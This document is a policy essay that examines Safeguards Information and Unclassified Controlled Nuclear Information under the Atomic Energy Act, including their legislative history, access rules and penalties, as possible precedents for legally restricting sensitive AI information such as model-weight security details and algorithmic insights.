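# Safeguards Information and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information as precedents for controlling AI information

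## Nuclear information that is restricted but not classified

Safeguards Information (SGI) and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) are two categories of unclassified information that the United States government withholds from the public by law. SGI consists of security details about civilian nuclear facilities and materials, such as a power plant's guard procedures or the location of equipment that a saboteur would want to reach. UCNI consists of government information about the design and security of nuclear defense facilities and materials, along with some information about nuclear weapons themselves. Congress created both categories by amending the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main US nuclear statute. Section 147, added in 1980, put the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, in charge of SGI. Section 148, added in 1981, gave the Department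 of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons program, authority over UCNI.

Both categories are relevant to AI policy because some information about AI may be too sensitive to publish but poorly suited to the classification system, which relies on background investigations and locked rooms. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear information around 1980.

### Classification and its gaps

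Information is classified when an authorized official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Presidents set the rules by executive order, and officials mark what they classify as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* page, a person must have both a clearance and a need to know to see classified information. A clearance is a formal government finding, after an investigation, that the person may have access. A need to know means that a recognized task requires that particular information.

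Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the need-to-know rule in nuclear work to a committee of civilian scientists that President Roosevelt approved in June 1940. The committee adopted the rule largely to convince the Army and Navy that academics could keep secrets. Physicists had already begun to censor themselves by then. One paper they held back reported that carbon, in the form of graphite, would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. But Leo Szilard, the physicist who had pressed his colleagues to stop publishing, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that restricting communication between research groups had badly set back the American effort. Without those restrictions, he thought, scientists would have realized in the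 fall of 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for a bomb.

Congress set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it nearly unchanged in the 1954 act. Restricted Data is all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Data that fits this definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone originates it, without any decision by an official, so specialists call it "born classified". The government reads the rule as covering even data originated by a private citizen working alone. Relyea, in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*, reviewed the legislative history of both acts and found no clear sign that Congress intended this.

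The 1954 act also ended the government's monopoly on nuclear energy, which opened gaps in its control of nuclear information. Private companies could now build and run reactors under license. Officials had no good way to classify a utility's plan for defending its reactor against saboteurs, because the plan was neither weapons data nor a description of a government program. Between 1955 and 1978, officials also declassified a great deal of Restricted Data, partly to help the new industry. The act denied the agency any power to restrict information beyond what some law granted, and Quist explains that the government took this to mean it could never again restrict data it had declassified.

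The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) made the gaps matter more because it lets anyone request a federal agency's records and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. The third exemption covers records that another statute protects. An agency therefore has a much stronger case for withholding an unclassified document if Congress has passed a law protecting that kind of document.

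Agencies did have their own labels for such material. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), even before the attacks of September 2001 they were using "sensitive but unclassified" for information that did not meet the standard for classification, though no statute defined the term. Staff can follow such a label, but it does not by itself justify withholding information requested under FOIA. The executive branch has since set up a common program, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), for marking and handling unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. UCNI is now one of its categories. The Department of Defense's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information* entry gives the warning required on UCNI documents, including its reference to civil and criminal penalties under section 148.

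The two nuclear categories are unclassified but restricted by statute, which places them between classified information and other sensitive unclassified information. SGI is near the classified end of this range. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes its handling as more like that of Confidential information than that of other sensitive unclassified information.

### United States v. The Progressive

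Shortly before Congress created this layer, the government tried to use the Restricted Data rules against a magazine. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, recounts the case. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, based on his own independent research, for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. DOE received a copy on February 27 with a request to check its technical accuracy, and its reviewers decided that parts of it were Restricted Data. DOE offered to allow publication if the magazine cut and recast those parts, but the editors refused.

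On March 9 the Justice Department obtained a temporary restraining order, and on March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. American courts very rarely allow "prior restraints", orders that stop speech before it happens. The Supreme Court presumes them unconstitutional unless the government can justify them, and in 1971 it had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

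Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized nation avoid failed approaches and develop a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think the article alone would enable a country to build one, since it would also need heavy industry and a body of skilled scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He compared publication to printing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had given in 1931 as an example of speech that a government might stop in advance. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which he considered mostly history and more likely to embarrass the country than to endanger it.

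The magazine's lawyers had two main replies. The first was that the information was already available to any diligent reader. The government answered that facts from the public domain can become restricted once someone has drawn them together and made sense of them, a position that applies well beyond hydrogen bombs. The lawyers' second reply was that the Atomic Energy Act forbade people to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data but did not mention publishing. Warren thought publishing was plainly a way of communicating. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, later objected before a House subcommittee that the Constitution required the government to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm, not just that the material belonged to a restricted category.

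During the appeal, a researcher working for the defense found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Then, on August 27, a California programmer named Charles Hansen sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter with substantially the same data as Morland's article. On September 15, the Justice Department obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing the letter. The *Madison Press Connection*, which no order covered, printed it the next day. The government dropped the case on September 17, and the court of appeals never ruled.

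DOE told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that it had nonetheless succeeded in getting courts to enforce the act. That fairly describes the orders, but the information came out anyway. Warren's opinion is weak authority for restraining private writers because it is a single trial judge's view at a preliminary stage.

Neither Quist nor DOE, in their accounts of sections 147 and 148, cites this defeat as a reason for them. The library shelves episode suggests a closer link, because it showed how hard it was to recover weapons information after a mistaken release, and Congress took up a form of that problem in 1981.

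### How Congress came to write the two sections

In the late 1970s the NRC concluded that it should protect information about how its licensees guarded reactors, fuel shipments and stored fuel. The executive order then in force allowed it to classify government programs for safeguarding nuclear materials, but a licensee's plan was a private company's document about its own plant. Quist recounts that the NRC therefore asked Congress for separate authority, which led to Section 147.

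Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authority to restrict Safeguards Information in *Public Law 96-295*, the act of June 30, 1980 that authorized the NRC's budget. Relyea notes that Representative Toby Moffett raised concerns in the House about the effect on FOIA in December 1979. House and Senate negotiators also debated how likely harm from disclosure had to be. They dropped "could have" a significant adverse effect because the NRC could satisfy it too easily, rejected "is likely to" because it would require better than even odds, and settled on "could reasonably be expected to". That phrase already appeared in the executive order on classification, so Congress borrowed part of the test for an unclassified category from the system for classified information.

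Accounts of section 148's origin differ in emphasis. According to DOE's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), published in the Federal Register, Congress and the department had grown worried by 1981 about terrorist or other criminal attacks on nuclear defense sites. They saw terrorist violence becoming more frequent and sophisticated, and the technical means for attacks, including published information, becoming easier to obtain. Much of the relevant information was already classified, but some sensitive information could not be classified "for operational or legal reasons". Section 148 was meant to protect such information about DOE's defense programs, as section 147 did for commercial plants.

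Quist puts more weight on the declassified weapons data. Some of what officials released between 1955 and 1978 turned out to be more useful to countries seeking nuclear weapons than expected, and India's 1974 nuclear test added to the concern. DOE could not reclassify the material, and Quist infers that this was "probably" why Congress gave DOE power over some declassified data. The text of section 148 partly supports him, because it covers weapon design information that was once Restricted Data, which concern about physical security would not explain. The two accounts are compatible, since concern about terrorism explains the parts of section 148 that resemble section 147, and regret over past declassification explains much of what Congress added.

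Congress enacted the provision quickly. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Fiscal Year 1982 Department of Energy Authorization for National Security Programs* (1981) reproduces the budget bill for DOE's defense work from a March hearing, and that bill had no section on unclassified information. According to Quist's notes, section 148 was introduced in the Senate on November 3, 1981. Sixteen days later the House approved the negotiated bill by 335 votes to 55, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 305*. The bill became law on December 4 as Congress' *Public Law 97-90* (1981), which mostly authorized spending, including $369 million for weapons testing. Because the House voted on the whole defense package, the vote is weak evidence of what members thought about controlling unclassified information.

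The Senate's text had confined section 148 to "atomic energy defense programs". The negotiators dropped that limit, perhaps also in haste, and Congress restored it in 1983. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary of an authorization bill also lists an amendment by Senator Gary Hart to align the procedures that DOE and the NRC had to follow when withholding information under the two sections. By then DOE was preparing its first rules for UCNI. Librarians soon objected that the proposal covered documents already in public collections, according to the Association of College & Research Libraries' *Washington Hotline*.

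### The AI information at issue

A legal category for AI information modeled on SGI or UCNI would restrict some information about AI without classifying it. Three kinds of information might plausibly belong in it, and they differ a good deal in who could misuse them and who has a legitimate claim to see them.

Security details of sites that hold model weights are the most familiar kind of AI information that such controls might cover. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The security details would include a data center's layout, the controls on who can reach the weights, the methods for detecting intruders, and any weaknesses the company has found but not yet fixed. A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a disloyal employee could use these details to plan theft or sabotage. Government inspectors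 and outside security auditors need much the same details to judge whether the protection is adequate, and legislators may need at least some of them to check a company's claims.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems, such as a training method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power. Some insights are simple enough to explain in a conversation, so an employee who changes jobs can take one along without copying a file. A rival company or foreign laboratory could use it to catch up without doing the research, and a group with few chips could use it to build a dangerous system that would otherwise require more computing power than it has. But officials who base rules on the amount of computing power used in training need to know when a new method changes what that amount can achieve. Independent evaluators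 may need to understand the method to test a model properly, and safety researchers may need it to check whether their own techniques still work.

A speed-up metric measures how much AI is accelerating AI research. A laboratory might compare how long its researchers take over a set of projects with and without AI assistance, or estimate how much faster its models are improving than they would with human effort alone. A competitor or rival government could use the metric to judge how advanced a laboratory is and whether automating research is worthwhile, which could prompt them to move money and chips into the same effort. The metric would not help anyone break into a building or train a model. Regulators, outside evaluators, a company's own directors, and arguably the public need it for oversight, since a rising figure may be an early warning that AI systems will soon improve faster than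 anyone has prepared for.

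## What sections 147 and 148 of the Atomic Energy Act allow and forbid

Whether either nuclear category would make a good model for restricting AI information depends first on what Congress authorized. Sections 147 and 148 are each about a page long and share much of their wording, so they are easy to compare. They establish how much power each agency has and what conditions Congress attached to it. Evidence of how officials use that power has to come from audits, disputes and enforcement records.

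Sections 147 and 148 restrict documents only through agency action. As codified, section 147 provides that the NRC "shall" issue regulations or orders to prohibit unauthorized disclosure, and section 148 gives the Secretary of Energy much the same instruction. Under either section, the agency must also decide that disclosure would do a particular kind of harm. Restricted Data needs no such decision because it is classified from the moment it is created.

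### The two lists of subjects

Section 147 covers three subjects. The first is how a nuclear licensee protects and tracks special nuclear material, at a fixed site or in transit. The second is how it protects source material (mainly natural uranium and thorium) and byproduct material (mainly radioactive material created in reactors). The third is the protection and location of equipment vital to a plant's safety, which might include the pumps that cool a reactor.

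Congress narrowed all three by requiring that the information "specifically" identify a licensee's or license applicant's "detailed" measures. That would cover one plant's guard schedule but not a textbook chapter on how to guard reactors.

Section 146 limits the NRC to powers granted by law, so it cannot add a subject to the list just because the subject looks dangerous. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, however, the NRC reserves the power to extend SGI protection to facilities and materials that its rules do not yet describe, provided that the information is within the scope of section 147. For example, the NRC could extend protection to the security plan for a new type of nuclear plant, but not to the design of the plant's reactor core, because reactor design is not on the list.

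Section 148, also in the U.S. Code, has a broader list:

- the design of production facilities, which make plutonium or enrich uranium, and of utilization facilities, which are mostly reactors;
- security measures for those facilities, for the nuclear material in them and for nuclear material in transit;
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and their components, if the government has declassified that information.

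The information need only be "pertaining to" one of these subjects, which is a much looser connection than section 147 requires. The phrase could cover a general description as well as one site's detailed plans.

Under section 142 of the act (42 U.S.C. § 2162), officials declassify Restricted Data after determining that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials have therefore usually already judged the weapons data in the third item safe enough to publish. Section 148 lets the Secretary later reach a different conclusion and restrict the data without reclassifying it.

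### The adverse effect test

To control information on the list, the agency must also find that disclosure meets what DOE's rules call the adverse effect test, which the two sections state in nearly identical words. Disclosure must be reasonably likely, in the sense the 1980 negotiators settled on, to do significant harm to public health and safety or to national defense and security by "significantly increasing the likelihood" of certain acts. In section 147 the acts are theft, diversion (moving material from its authorized use to another) and sabotage. Section 148 adds the illegal production of nuclear weapons.

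The last part of the test limits officials the most. To restrict a document, an official must explain how its disclosure could lead to one of the named acts and judge that disclosure would make that act significantly more likely. A general sense that the document is sensitive is not enough, and other kinds of harm don't count. For example, an official can't restrict a plant's security report because it would embarrass the owner, lower its share price or provoke a lawsuit, since none of these makes theft or sabotage more likely.

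But the test sets no numerical threshold. It applies "significantly" to both the harm and the increase in likelihood, but Congress did not define the word, and nobody can measure the probability that someone will sabotage a reactor. Two careful officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same floor plan. The test is probably better at ruling out improper reasons for secrecy than at settling close cases.

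### Information that has already been released

In deciding whether the increase in likelihood meets the test, the Secretary "may consider" how likely the illegal production, theft, diversion or sabotage would be if the information had never been available (section 148(a)(3)). This baseline matters for information already in circulation, because restricting it is hard to justify under the more natural comparison with the world as it is.

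The choice of baseline can determine whether a report meets the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the chance of a group illegally building a nuclear weapon over some period would be 1 in 10,000 if a certain report had never left the government. Fifty libraries now hold the report, and the chance is 5 in 10,000. Releasing one more copy would raise it to 5.01 in 10,000. The extra copy adds almost nothing to the current risk, so the report fails the test if the Secretary uses that baseline. But the report's availability has made the risk five times what it would be if nobody outside the government had ever seen it, and the Secretary could reasonably call that increase significant.

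Section 147 has no such clause, probably because a utility's guard plan is normally secret to begin with. By contrast, officials had already decided to let people publish declassified weapons data. Without (a)(3), much of the third subject in section 148 might have failed the adverse effect test, leaving DOE with a power it could rarely use. For UCNI, the clause also weakens the argument that lawyers for *The Progressive* made in 1979, that the government cannot reasonably suppress what any diligent reader can find.

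The clause allows the Secretary to make the comparison but does not require it, and the comparison is only one consideration in applying the test. The Secretary must still impose no more restriction than protection requires, and one could argue that restricting a report already on the shelves of fifty libraries protects very little.

DOE partly accepts that argument in its own rules. Under *10 CFR Part 1017*, a Reviewing Official, the trained person who decides whether a document contains UCNI, must first check whether the document is widely available to the public, such as in a library or through an ordinary internet search. If it is, DOE cannot control that document, but it can still control the same information in a different document that few people have seen. DOE might therefore withhold a memo whose contents anyone can read in a published report. This seemingly absurd restriction may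 make sense if the memo would help a thief by confirming which of several published accounts is correct.

### Duties and exceptions

Both sections require the agency to apply "the minimum restrictions needed" to protect the public or the national defense. This instruction is clear enough but hard to enforce by itself, since an official can nearly always think of a reason for a restriction.

Section 147 backs the instruction by requiring the NRC to report to Congress whenever it issues a regulation or order under the section. The report must identify the type of information the NRC intends to protect, state why disclosure would meet the adverse effect test, and justify the restrictions as the minimum needed. It must also include "proposed alternative regulations or orders". The report is due when the NRC issues the regulation or order, so Congress learns of a decision already made, and the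 section gives it no veto. Critics in Congress do, however, get the agency's reasoning in writing. Section 148 requires no such report.

Both agencies must give notice of a proposed regulation and let the public comment on it. This requirement applies to regulations, but both sections also allow the agency to act by order, and neither requires public comment on an order. The NRC, unlike DOE, would still have to report to Congress on any such order.

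Section 147 also makes an exception for shipments: nothing in the Atomic Energy Act authorizes the NRC to prohibit public disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of source material, byproduct material, high-level nuclear waste or irradiated reactor fuel. A town on the route of a spent fuel shipment has an interest in knowing about it, and the NRC cannot keep the route secret by calling it a security detail. The exception is narrow. It does not mention special nuclear material as such, so it gives no right to know the route of a plutonium shipment, and it does not mention departure times or the number of guards. Congress in effect decided in advance that the public's claim to information about routes and quantities outweighed its possible use to a saboteur, rather than leaving the NRC to weigh the two case by case.

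Neither section authorizes an agency to withhold information from congressional committees ("duly authorized" committees in section 147, "appropriate" ones in section 148). An agency therefore cannot cite either section as its reason for refusing such a committee. However, these clauses do not order the agency to hand anything over, and they do not cover individual members of Congress.

DOE's rules contain some limits that Congress did not write into section 148. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), UCNI cannot include basic scientific information (the results of research aimed at fundamental understanding rather than practical application), personal health information such as records of radiation exposure, or information on transporting low-level radioactive waste. The rules also forbid officials from using the label to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative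 error, to spare a person or organization embarrassment, or to restrain competition. These protections are sensible but less secure than the statutory ones, because DOE could remove them through another round of notice and comment.

### Penalties and court review

Anyone who breaks the NRC's rules on SGI, "whether or not a licensee", can face a civil penalty, a fine that the agency imposes without a criminal trial. Section 147 uses the limit in section 234 of the act, which the U.S. Code gives as $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The 1980 law that created section 147 also raised that limit from $5,000.

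Section 148 sets its own maximum civil penalty of $100,000 and uses only the notice and collection procedures of section 234. It omits the clause that counts each day of a violation separately, so the penalty for a month-long violation might be much lower under section 148 than under section 147.

Inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum penalties. The Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) set the 2025 maximum at $337,966 for a UCNI violation and $187,668 for a violation of the department's classified information security rules. A contractor could therefore in theory pay more for mishandling an unclassified document than a classified one. This is probably because Congress set the original amounts in different years, not because it judged UCNI more important.

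Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2024), DOE begins the process of imposing a UCNI penalty by sending the person a preliminary notice with the facts and the proposed amount. The person has 30 days to reply. If DOE then issues a final notice with a penalty, the person can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, where DOE must prove that the violation more likely than not occurred. Carelessness can be enough for a penalty, since DOE's definition of unauthorized dissemination includes negligent transfers. DOE can also order corrective action from someone who has created a risk of disclosure without breaking any rule, and can seek a penalty if the person ignores the order.

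Both sections place the agency's rules on SGI and UCNI under section 223 of the act, which makes only willful violations criminal. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, or twenty years and $20,000 if the violator meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Disclosing Restricted Data with the same intent can bring life imprisonment, and disclosing it with reason to believe that someone will use it for those ends can bring ten years. Congress evidently regarded disclosure of the two unclassified categories as less serious, but someone who knowingly leaks a reactor's guard plan to make a point about poor security still risks prison.

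Section 232 of the act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop a person who is about to violate the act or any regulation under it. In principle, the government could use it to prevent a newspaper from printing SGI. But the government would face the same constitutional presumption against prior restraint as in *The Progressive*, and it would be trying to protect information that Congress had not thought serious enough to classify.

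Both sections also let courts review any agency determination about whether the section applies, under the procedure for FOIA lawsuits. A federal judge decides the question afresh and may read the disputed record in private, and the agency bears the burden of justifying secrecy. This review is a real check on the adverse effect test, although plaintiffs generally have to argue about documents they have not seen.

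### Changes since 1981

Section 148 originally had no clause on judicial review and did not require DOE to publish regular reports. Congress added both provisions in January 1983. This fits the stated purpose of Senator Hart's amendment, which was to align DOE's procedures with the NRC's.

The same law restored section 148's limit to atomic energy defense programs. Without that limit, the section had covered the design of all production and utilization facilities, including commercial power reactors. The amendment prevented DOE from arguing that it had authority over unclassified design information about the whole civilian nuclear industry.

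Later changes mostly reduced reporting. Section 147 had required the NRC to report to Congress every quarter on how it had applied each of its SGI rules and orders. That requirement ended on May 15, 2000, under a general law that terminated many recurring reports to Congress. The NRC must still justify each new rule. In January 2013, Congress also repealed the requirement that DOE report quarterly to interested members of the public.

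DOE's regulations still require a quarterly report. In it, the Office of Classification must identify any information that it has determined to be UCNI for the first time, and explain how the information meets the criteria and why the restriction is the minimum necessary. Anyone can write to the office for a copy. Because the duty now rests on DOE's own rule, DOE could drop it without going back to Congress.

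The UCNI rule seems fairly settled. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* proposed to add expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, including two sets of rules on Restricted Data, but did not list the UCNI rule. DOE gave no specific reason for leaving it out, but may have done so because section 148 requires the Secretary to have such rules. DOE later withdrew the measure and chose ordinary notice and comment instead, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*.

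### Whose information each category reaches

The most important difference between the two categories is how they treat private information. A utility's guard plan can be SGI even if the utility wrote it with its own staff and money and the government never owns a copy. The NRC's rules bind every licensee and applicant, and any "other person who produces, receives, or acquires" SGI. That includes a security consultant who works from the plan and, as the rule is written, a stranger who finds a lost copy.

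UCNI covers more technical subjects, but DOE's rules confine it to "Government information", which they define as facts or concepts that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Such information remains UCNI after the government shares it with a private person. A contractor that runs a weapons plant therefore has to protect a great deal of UCNI, but a company that works out the same facts itself, without a government contract or government data, does not have to protect them as UCNI.

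The limit to "Government information" appears in DOE's regulations but not in section 148, which covers "unclassified information" about defense programs without specifying who produced it. DOE could therefore try to extend the rule to some privately generated information about those programs. A court would then have to decide whether Congress had authorized that, and the 1983 amendment would give an opponent a good argument that it had not.

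Restricted Data has no such limit, since its definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry reproduces, covers "all data" on its subjects.

| | SGI | UCNI | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Security details of licensed facilities and materials | Design and security of defense facilities and materials, and some declassified weapons data | Nuclear weapons, production of special nuclear material, and its use for energy |
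| Whose information | A licensee's or applicant's | The government's | Anyone's, as the government reads the act |
| Does it bind private holders? | Yes | Yes, if the information is the government's | Yes |
| Does it cover technical knowledge that a private party generated for itself? | No | No | Yes, as the government reads the act |

Suppose a private company invents a cheaper way to enrich uranium and builds a licensed plant to use it. The plant's alarm system and guard rotations would be SGI, but the enrichment method would not, because it is not a security measure. The method would not be UCNI either, because the government neither produced it nor controls it. To keep the method secret, the government would have to treat it as Restricted Data, which would require clearances for the company's engineers and carry a possible life sentence for passing it to a foreign power. Neither section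 provides a milder control for private technical knowledge, which is the kind of knowledge an AI company mostly has.

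## Who may see the information and how it must be handled

Sections 147 and 148 largely let the NRC and DOE decide how to protect the information. Neither agency requires a clearance. The NRC checks the background of each person who wants to see SGI. DOE requires no background check for UCNI and grants access mainly based on the person's job. Its procedure for deciding which documents to control is more elaborate than the NRC's.

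### Access to Safeguards Information

The NRC has decided in advance what most SGI is. Its main rule, eCFR's *§ 73.22 Protection of Safeguards Information* (the eCFR is the online edition of federal regulations), lists a site's full security plan, alarm layouts, patrol schedules and lock combinations. It also lists the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack, and the document describing the attackers that a plant must be able to resist. Because these items are listed, a plant's staff can reserve the adverse effect test for less predictable material, such as an engineering analysis that reveals details of one site.

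Under the rule, a drawing of the security system counts as SGI only if members of the public could not easily discern what it shows, so the position of a fence beside a public road would probably not be SGI.

The part of an inspection report that reveals an uncorrected security weakness is SGI. Once the plant has fixed the weakness, officials can consider releasing that part, but they must take into account whether it would expose other plants with similar systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may treat a serious uncorrected weakness as classified, a level above SGI, even at a plant that is not a classified facility.

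A person must meet three requirements to see SGI:

- The person must have a need to know.
- The FBI must check the person's criminal history. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, requires fingerprints from anyone allowed to see SGI. The prints go to the Attorney General through the NRC, and whoever has to conduct the check pays for it.
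- The person must be "trustworthy and reliable", based on a background check or another method that the NRC has approved.

Under the NRC's procedure for inspecting compliance with the Code of Federal Regulations, the background check must cover at least the person's identity, employment history, education and personal references.

In an ordinary case, the security department of the private company that owns the plant decides who may see SGI. The government reviews those decisions afterward, if at all, whereas with a clearance it makes the decision itself before any access. NRC inspectors examine how the company screens people and may ask for a list of everyone with access and the job duties that require it, but they use this procedure only when they have already noticed that a plant is protecting SGI poorly.

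Some people can skip the fingerprinting and background checks because of their occupation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Relief from fingerprinting, identification and criminal history records checks* exempts the NRC's own employees, police, Tribal officials, and representatives of the International Atomic Energy Agency whom the NRC has certified. Contractors and consultants to exempt people qualify if they have already passed equivalent checks. Everyone who is exempt must still have a need to know. Under eCFR's *§ 73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information*, the NRC presumes that police forces' own procedures protect SGI well enough. A sheriff's office that holds part of a plant's emergency plan can therefore handle it like its other sensitive files.

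An FBI records check should reveal a conviction for violence, and a former employer might report dishonesty, but neither would reveal much about a person with a clean record whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited. That may be acceptable at a reactor. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) notes that plants must prepare mainly for attackers other than states. A company protecting AI model weights from a foreign government would have less reason to rely on such checks.

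### An outside expert asks for a security plan

Suppose a citizens' group opposes a license for a new reactor in an NRC hearing. It hires a retired security engineer, who asks to see the plant's security plan.

Someone must first decide whether the engineer has a need to know. In NRC hearings, whoever originated the information normally decides. Here that is the utility, which has a conflict of interest because it is the group's opponent. But when the NRC's staff also have the document, as they would after the utility submitted it with its application, they make the decision under the eCFR. If they refuse, the group can take the dispute to the official presiding over the hearing. The engineer would presumably do better to ask for the chapters that bear on the group's argument than for the whole plan.

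She then gives her fingerprints and goes through the background check. The SGI rule sets no deadline for either, which could matter if the hearing has a tight schedule.

If she passes, she can read the plan, but she must keep it under her control or lock it in an approved container. Notes that repeat its details are also SGI, so she cannot type them on a laptop she uses for ordinary email. She cannot describe the details to the group's members unless they have a need to know and have passed the same checks. The group may therefore have to pay for an argument that most of its members cannot read.

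She would have a much weaker case if she wanted the plan for a book. Under the rule, only people taking part in an NRC hearing have a way to dispute a need-to-know decision. The NRC can authorize exceptions, but the rule gives an author no right to one. Independent AI evaluators and safety researchers could be in the same position under a similar system, unless its rules gave them a recognized role.

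### How DOE decides what is UCNI

Information must meet five conditions to be UCNI under DOE's rules, as the Federal Register sets them out:

1. It is government information.
2. It concerns atomic energy defense programs.
3. It falls within one of the three subjects in section 148.
4. It meets the adverse effect test.
5. It is not exempt.

The UCNI rules exempt basic science, health information, low-level waste transport and SGI. Exempting SGI keeps the same information from falling under two sets of rules.

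DOE's definitions narrow the category further. The design of an enrichment plant can be UCNI only if the equipment belongs to the government or uses related technology that the government provided. The definitions include reactors that power naval ships, reactors that produce tritium for weapons, and government research reactors, but not commercial power plants.

The Secretary of Energy, or someone the Secretary designates, decides whether specific information is UCNI and puts the decision into written guidance. DOE Reviewing Officials then compare individual documents with that guidance. Because they do not have to estimate how much a floor plan would help a saboteur, two officials are less likely to disagree about the same plan. The drawback is that the people writing the guidance have to anticipate what documents will contain. When the guidance does not cover something that looks sensitive,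 the Reviewing Official must refer the matter upward, ideally with a written recommendation.

A Reviewing Official must complete DOE-approved training and pass a test on using the guidance. The authority lasts at most three years, and only while the person stays in the same job. After that, the official must pass the test again. An official cannot delegate the authority, and a colleague who fills in does not acquire it.

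DOE can give this authority to contractors' employees as well as its own. An employee of the company that runs a weapons plant might therefore decide whether the public can read a report about the company's mistakes. DOE addresses this conflict by banning use of the label to hide wrongdoing or error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or prevent or delay the release of information that does not properly qualify.

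The ban depends on motive, and an official who wants to suppress a report is unlikely to write that down. The marking requirements probably do more to discourage abuse. The front of every UCNI document must show the Reviewing Official's name, the date and the guidance used, so another official can check whether the guidance supports the decision.

### A Reviewing Official checks a report

Suppose a storm cuts the power at a government plant that stores plutonium for weapons, and an engineer who works for the plant's contractor writes a report about the outage. The report contains a diagram of the alarm system's backup wiring and the staff's radiation readings from that night. It also describes how managers had put off replacing a generator to save money.

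An engineer who thinks her report may contain UCNI must send it to a Reviewing Official before she finishes it, files it or sends it outside her organization. If the official works outside her organization, she must mark the front of the report "Protect as UCNI Pending Review" and send it with the same precautions as UCNI.

A new internal report is not already widely available to the public, so the official then compares its contents with the guidance. The wiring diagram shows a security measure for nuclear material, and we assume the guidance lists backup power for alarms as UCNI because a thief could disable it. The radiation readings are exempt as health information.

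The passage about the generator is harder to judge. It would embarrass the managers, which is not a permitted reason to restrict it. But if nobody has replaced the generator, the passage also reveals that the alarms may fail in the next power cut, and a thief could use that. The official could properly mark the passage as UCNI if the guidance covers it, even though the managers would benefit. After the contractor installs a new generator, the case for restricting the passage would be much weaker, and a Reviewing Official could remove the marking if the guidance allowed it.

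Suppose the report also describes a new kind of motion sensor that the guidance does not mention. The official thinks the description should be UCNI, so he refers the question to the DOE official responsible for such cases.

Once he has his answers, he marks the front of the report and the bottom of either every page of text or only the pages that contain UCNI. Marking only the pages that contain UCNI makes it easier for later readers to see what they can share.

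If a newspaper then requests the report under FOIA, a different person, called a Denying Official, decides whether to refuse. The Denying Official must make sure that the Reviewing Official interpreted the guidance correctly, and can withhold all or part of the report. In this case the Denying Official should probably withhold the diagram and release most of the rest, unless another FOIA exemption applies.

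DOE does not require a UCNI review of documents that went into permanent files before May 22, 1985, as long as they stay there. If one of these documents is likely to contain UCNI, a Reviewing Official must check it before anyone distributes it.

### Access to UCNI

The Reviewing Official who identifies UCNI in a document is the first person who can share it, or what DOE calls an Authorized Individual. An Authorized Individual can give the document to someone else who qualifies, and the recipient then becomes an Authorized Individual for that document. DOE calls this routine access. It requires no fingerprints, background check or application to a central office.

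To qualify, a person must need the information for official duties or another activity the government has authorized, and must belong to a group on DOE's list. For US citizens, the list includes federal, state, local and tribal government employees, members of Congress and their staff, emergency responders, and employees of government contractors. It also includes companies that need UCNI to bid on a government contract.

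Non-citizens can also have routine access to UCNI. Fewer categories of non-citizens than of citizens are eligible, but they include federal employees, contractors' employees, consultants, and people working under a formal research agreement with the government. A senior DOE official can also approve an activity for which other non-citizens need UCNI, and the Secretary can impose extra controls on any non-citizen's access. A French engineer at a DOE contractor may therefore be able to read a document that an American journalist cannot. AI laboratories hire researchers from many countries, so a rule based on citizenship alone could exclude the people who developed the information.

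The journalist could apply for limited access, which DOE offers to people who do not qualify for routine access. She would have to send a senior DOE official her name, address, date and place of birth, and citizenship, and explain which UCNI she wants and why. She would also have to certify that she will follow the rules and understands the penalties. The official considers how sensitive the information is, whether she is likely to pass it on, and whether she is likely to use it illegally. Within 30 days, DOE must either give her a decision or tell her when it will. If DOE grants access, she may not share the UCNI with anyone.

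That last condition makes limited access nearly useless for journalists. Such access might suit a historian who wants to check her own conclusions, or an academic who advises officials privately.

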